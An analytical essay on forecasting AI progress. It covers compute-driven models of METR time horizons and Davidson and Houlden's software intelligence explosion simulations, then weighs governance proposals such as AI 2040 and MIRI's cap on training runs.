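Whitfill and colleagues use the proportional case to forecast METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research, and that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research and development compute. With Y for the horizon, the first assumption is

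Y = F(A × C)

where F can be any smooth function. The logarithmic growth rate of the horizon is then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. In the long run, algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute, which by assumption equals g_C. Substituting this gives

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_C

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research and development compute also grew at a roughly constant exponential rate. If g_Y and g_C are both constant, γ must be constant too, so the horizon is proportional to a fixed power of effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

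Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. At the running example's growth rates, the horizon doubles every 7.0 months, the same as the historical trend. If physical compute growth slowed to 1.55 times a year, the doubling time would be 12 months if algorithmic progress continued at its old rate and 24 months if it slowed in proportion.

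Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They inferred most horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

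After allowing for different starting levels in each family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss, according to Hoffmann's equation for dividing compute between parameters and data. With this change, the slope explained 94.9% of the remaining variation.

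That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. One of them, Llama 3.1, gave an unusually low return to compute in the benchmark study that compared three Llama generations. The test also covers only the direct effect of compute, because the algorithms within a family don't change. If algorithms improved independently of compute, the lines would be just as straight, and a slowdown would leave progress at 59% instead of 29%. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim that compute drives algorithms, which comes from the idea-production law.

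To forecast compute, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. They extended it to 2030 with the company's projections, reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the computation each dollar buys would keep increasing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

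AI can then complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter at any date, so more of its growth has to happen after compute slows down. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

The delays would be larger if extra compute brings diminishing returns, and there are weak signs of this in the model families. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and puts the delay for week-long tasks at seven years instead of two. However, the forecast assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does, which overstates the delay if the adjustment takes years.

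A software intelligence explosion cannot happen in this model because research labour is not an input. No number of AI researchers would speed up algorithmic progress unless they also had more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and offer the forecast for a world where compute is the bottleneck, or for the time before an explosion begins. The forecast therefore can't be evidence that slower compute growth would prevent an explosion.

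### The forecast and the horizons of 2026

Measurements from 2026 are already above the forecast, although the slowdown it predicts hasn't begun. In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 6.5 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, and its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear exactly how far horizons are above the old trend.

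If the horizon now doubles every four months, as results from recent models suggest, proportional growth would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. So either each increase in effective compute now adds more to the horizon, or algorithms have been improving faster than the model allows. If γ is still 0.45 and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 22-fold a year. Reinforcement learning may be part of the explanation, since developers scaled it up cheaply from a low base and cannot do so as cheaply again.

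The faster trend also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. A working month is about 167 hours, so a 12-hour horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach it. The 50% horizon would reach a month around May 2027 if it doubled every four months, or in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. Both dates come before most of the projected slowdown, so the four-year delay for this milestone now looks much too long. Slower compute growth could still delay later milestones by years.

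### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

In the proportional model, algorithmic progress would fade towards zero if compute stopped growing. Models of a software intelligence explosion reach a different result because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden simulate this loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, with AI labour growing in proportion to the level of software.

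Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here r is the return to research effort from the previous section, and Davidson and Houlden consider values from 0.4 to 3.6. The exponent p measures how much research speeds up when more AI researchers work in parallel. The table uses a p of 0.3 for illustration, starts with their median eightfold speedup, and ignores any limit on how good software can get:

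| r | Change in the doubling time at each doubling | Software gain before the eightfold speedup is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | about 100-fold |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | about a trillion-fold |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | it never goes |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | it never goes |

In about 40% of their runs, r is below 1 and progress slows from the start. It dies out quickly only if r is low. At an r of 0.8, progress slows so gradually that software would probably get close to its limits before progress died out.

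Those limits eventually slow the other runs too. Davidson and Houlden lower r by an equal amount at each doubling, reaching zero when software can improve no further. A run that starts with r at 1.2 therefore accelerates only until r falls to 1, a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration ends before software has improved 50-fold, though progress is still very fast at that point.

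The simulations give about a 40% chance of at least three years of overall progress within four months, and about a 10% chance of at least ten. Over a full year, Davidson and Houlden don't expect progress to be 30 times as fast as in recent years without a major change in how AI works. They describe the model as a rough calculation and have little faith in the exact numbers.

In the running example, the speedup fades early if compute stays fixed. With compute's weight in research at 0.67 and AI doing all the research, r is only 0.28. Starting from an eightfold speedup, algorithms improve about 60-fold in 19 months, but by then they are improving no faster than before automation. After ten years the total gain is about 1,900-fold. Ten years at the pre-automation rate, with compute growing, would have given 59,000-fold.

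More chips would speed up such a run again, but would not make it explosive. Algorithms would eventually improve at a steady exponential rate proportional to that of compute, about 6-fold a year if compute grew 4.5-fold a year and 1.7-fold if it grew 1.55-fold.

The size of the initial speedup depends mostly on how much research is assumed to slow when each researcher has less compute. AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought that a tenfold cut would slow them by 40%. If progress is proportional to a power of compute, their answer implies an exponent of 0.22. Greenblatt's rough square-root rule has an exponent of 0.5, which implies a slowdown of 68% for the same cut. AI 2027 used the 40% figure and some further assumptions to estimate that full automation would speed up software progress 21-fold. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is much lower, at 8-fold. The lower estimate seems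 sensible because the 21-fold figure extrapolates from a tenfold cut in compute to a 900-fold increase in labour.

Forethought notes that fixed compute also makes retraining a constraint, because training each new generation of models could take months. Suppose a company's training run takes three months and its software becomes four times as efficient. The company can put four times the effective compute into its next three-month run or repeat the old run in about three weeks, but it can't do both. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden use part of each software gain to shorten training, and their broad conclusion still holds.

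A scale effect in past data would change several of the simulation's inputs. Davidson and Houlden already lower r to allow for it, but the starting pace needs the same correction, because an eightfold speedup means eight times the recent rate. The reconstruction of past progress discussed earlier gives a doubling time of 13 months at fixed compute, instead of 7, so the recent rate would be about half as fast and every stage of the simulation would take nearly twice as long.

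If larger runs bring new algorithms within reach, the amount of progress still available could instead increase. If compute stopped growing later, software could then have more room to improve.

### Letting compute grow while algorithms slow

Governments could also hold back one factor on purpose. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a policy instead of predicting events, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Participating countries make all AI research public and try to ensure that most further improvement comes from larger training runs.

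Compute is preferred because governments can control it. Once someone publishes a better algorithm, a secret project can use it too, but large clusters of chips are easier to find. In the scenario, the countries deliberately enter what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

According to Forethought, training runs in the scenario grow from 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to 10^32 in 2035, or 4.6 times a year, which is almost exactly the running example's rate. (The rate would be about 3.5 times a year if growth started from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025.) Compute growth therefore barely slows in this scenario, while Lifland and others expect it to slow sharply after 2027 even without a policy.

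A 10^32 FLOP run lasting four months at 40% utilisation would take about 24 billion H100-equivalents, roughly 1,200 times all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. In the scenario, this is possible because world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If AI and robots don't expand the economy that fast, compute would probably fall short of the scenario's path.

Even with algorithms frozen, the direct effect of physical compute growth would keep AI improving. Growth of 4.6 times a year would preserve about three-fifths of the running example's pace. If algorithms are now about 700 times as efficient as in 2020, a training run of 10^32 FLOP would equal about 7 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In orders of magnitude, this is about 70% of the way on Davidson's scale from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Compute growth at this pace would suit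 a plan to delay superintelligence by ten years, but not an indefinite pause.

The research effect makes algorithmic progress harder to slow. If compute were the only research input, and companies could use the new chips freely, algorithms would keep improving about threefold a year. The plan therefore needs rules on how companies use their clusters, as well as limits on the size of their largest runs. Its developers also think that publishing all research would weaken the incentive to look for better algorithms, because no company could keep a discovery to itself.

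One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* disputes this, noting that researchers have often given their best ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. He would rather restrict the spread of research so that nobody can build on a more efficient learning algorithm. A developer of the scenario replied that such secrecy would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks. The critic is probably right that publication would not stop people from looking for new ideas, though it would reduce what a company could earn from them.

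Forethought doubts the plan because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to find, so suppressing them at the largest companies gets harder as compute grows. But the same effect reduces the danger from secret projects, since an algorithm that works well only at 10^31 FLOP is of little use to a group with a small hidden cluster. The plan accordingly calls for regulators to steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, including algorithms that depend on scale.

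### A cap on training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes holding back both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of operations in each training run, tracks AI chips, checks what people use them for, and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI systems.

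Forethought gives the proposed maximum as 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute, a twentieth of GPT-4's and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. The direct effect would disappear for legal runs, since no one could train a stronger model by using more chips or running them longer.

Algorithms could still make up the difference. The time until a run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 depends on how fast they improve:

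| Algorithmic progress under the cap | Years to make up a 500-fold difference |
|---|---|
| 10× a year | 2.7 |
| 3× a year | 5.7 |
| Doubling every 13 months | 9.7 |

The proposal uses a rate of 3 times a year to justify its ban on some AI research. It admits that the ban is controversial and would normally be a bad idea. Forethought responds that this rate is probably too high for training runs of a fixed size, because it includes gains that appeared only as runs grew. If so, a cap would stay effective for longer than the proposal implies, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

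A cap on individual runs doesn't reduce the total number of chips. At 40% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could complete about 59 runs of 10^24 FLOP every day. Researchers could then test each idea at the largest scale the cap allows, which they rarely have enough compute to do today. If a shortage of near-frontier experiments holds back algorithmic progress, capping only the size of runs would remove that shortage. This is another reason why the proposal's limits on research and monitoring of chip use are important, even if past algorithmic progress depended heavily on scale.

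A low cap also makes hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in four months, more than 400 times the legal maximum and nearly as much as Grok 4's training used. One of the developers of *AI 2040* raised a similar concern about dismantling the chip industry. A secret project of that size gains little advantage when legal compute is plentiful, but it might be the first to automate AI research when there is almost none.

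Another option is to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue. Someone who worked on *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A*" and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 3 each year, it would close a 10,000-fold gap in 8.4 years. With a doubling time of 13 months, it would take 14.4 years, close to the lower end of that range. Reaching the upper end would require even slower progress, which is possible because scarce chips would also limit experiments and the number of AI researchers. But both calculations leave out any speedup from AI doing the research, and a single new algorithm that works well on small clusters could shorten the time by years.
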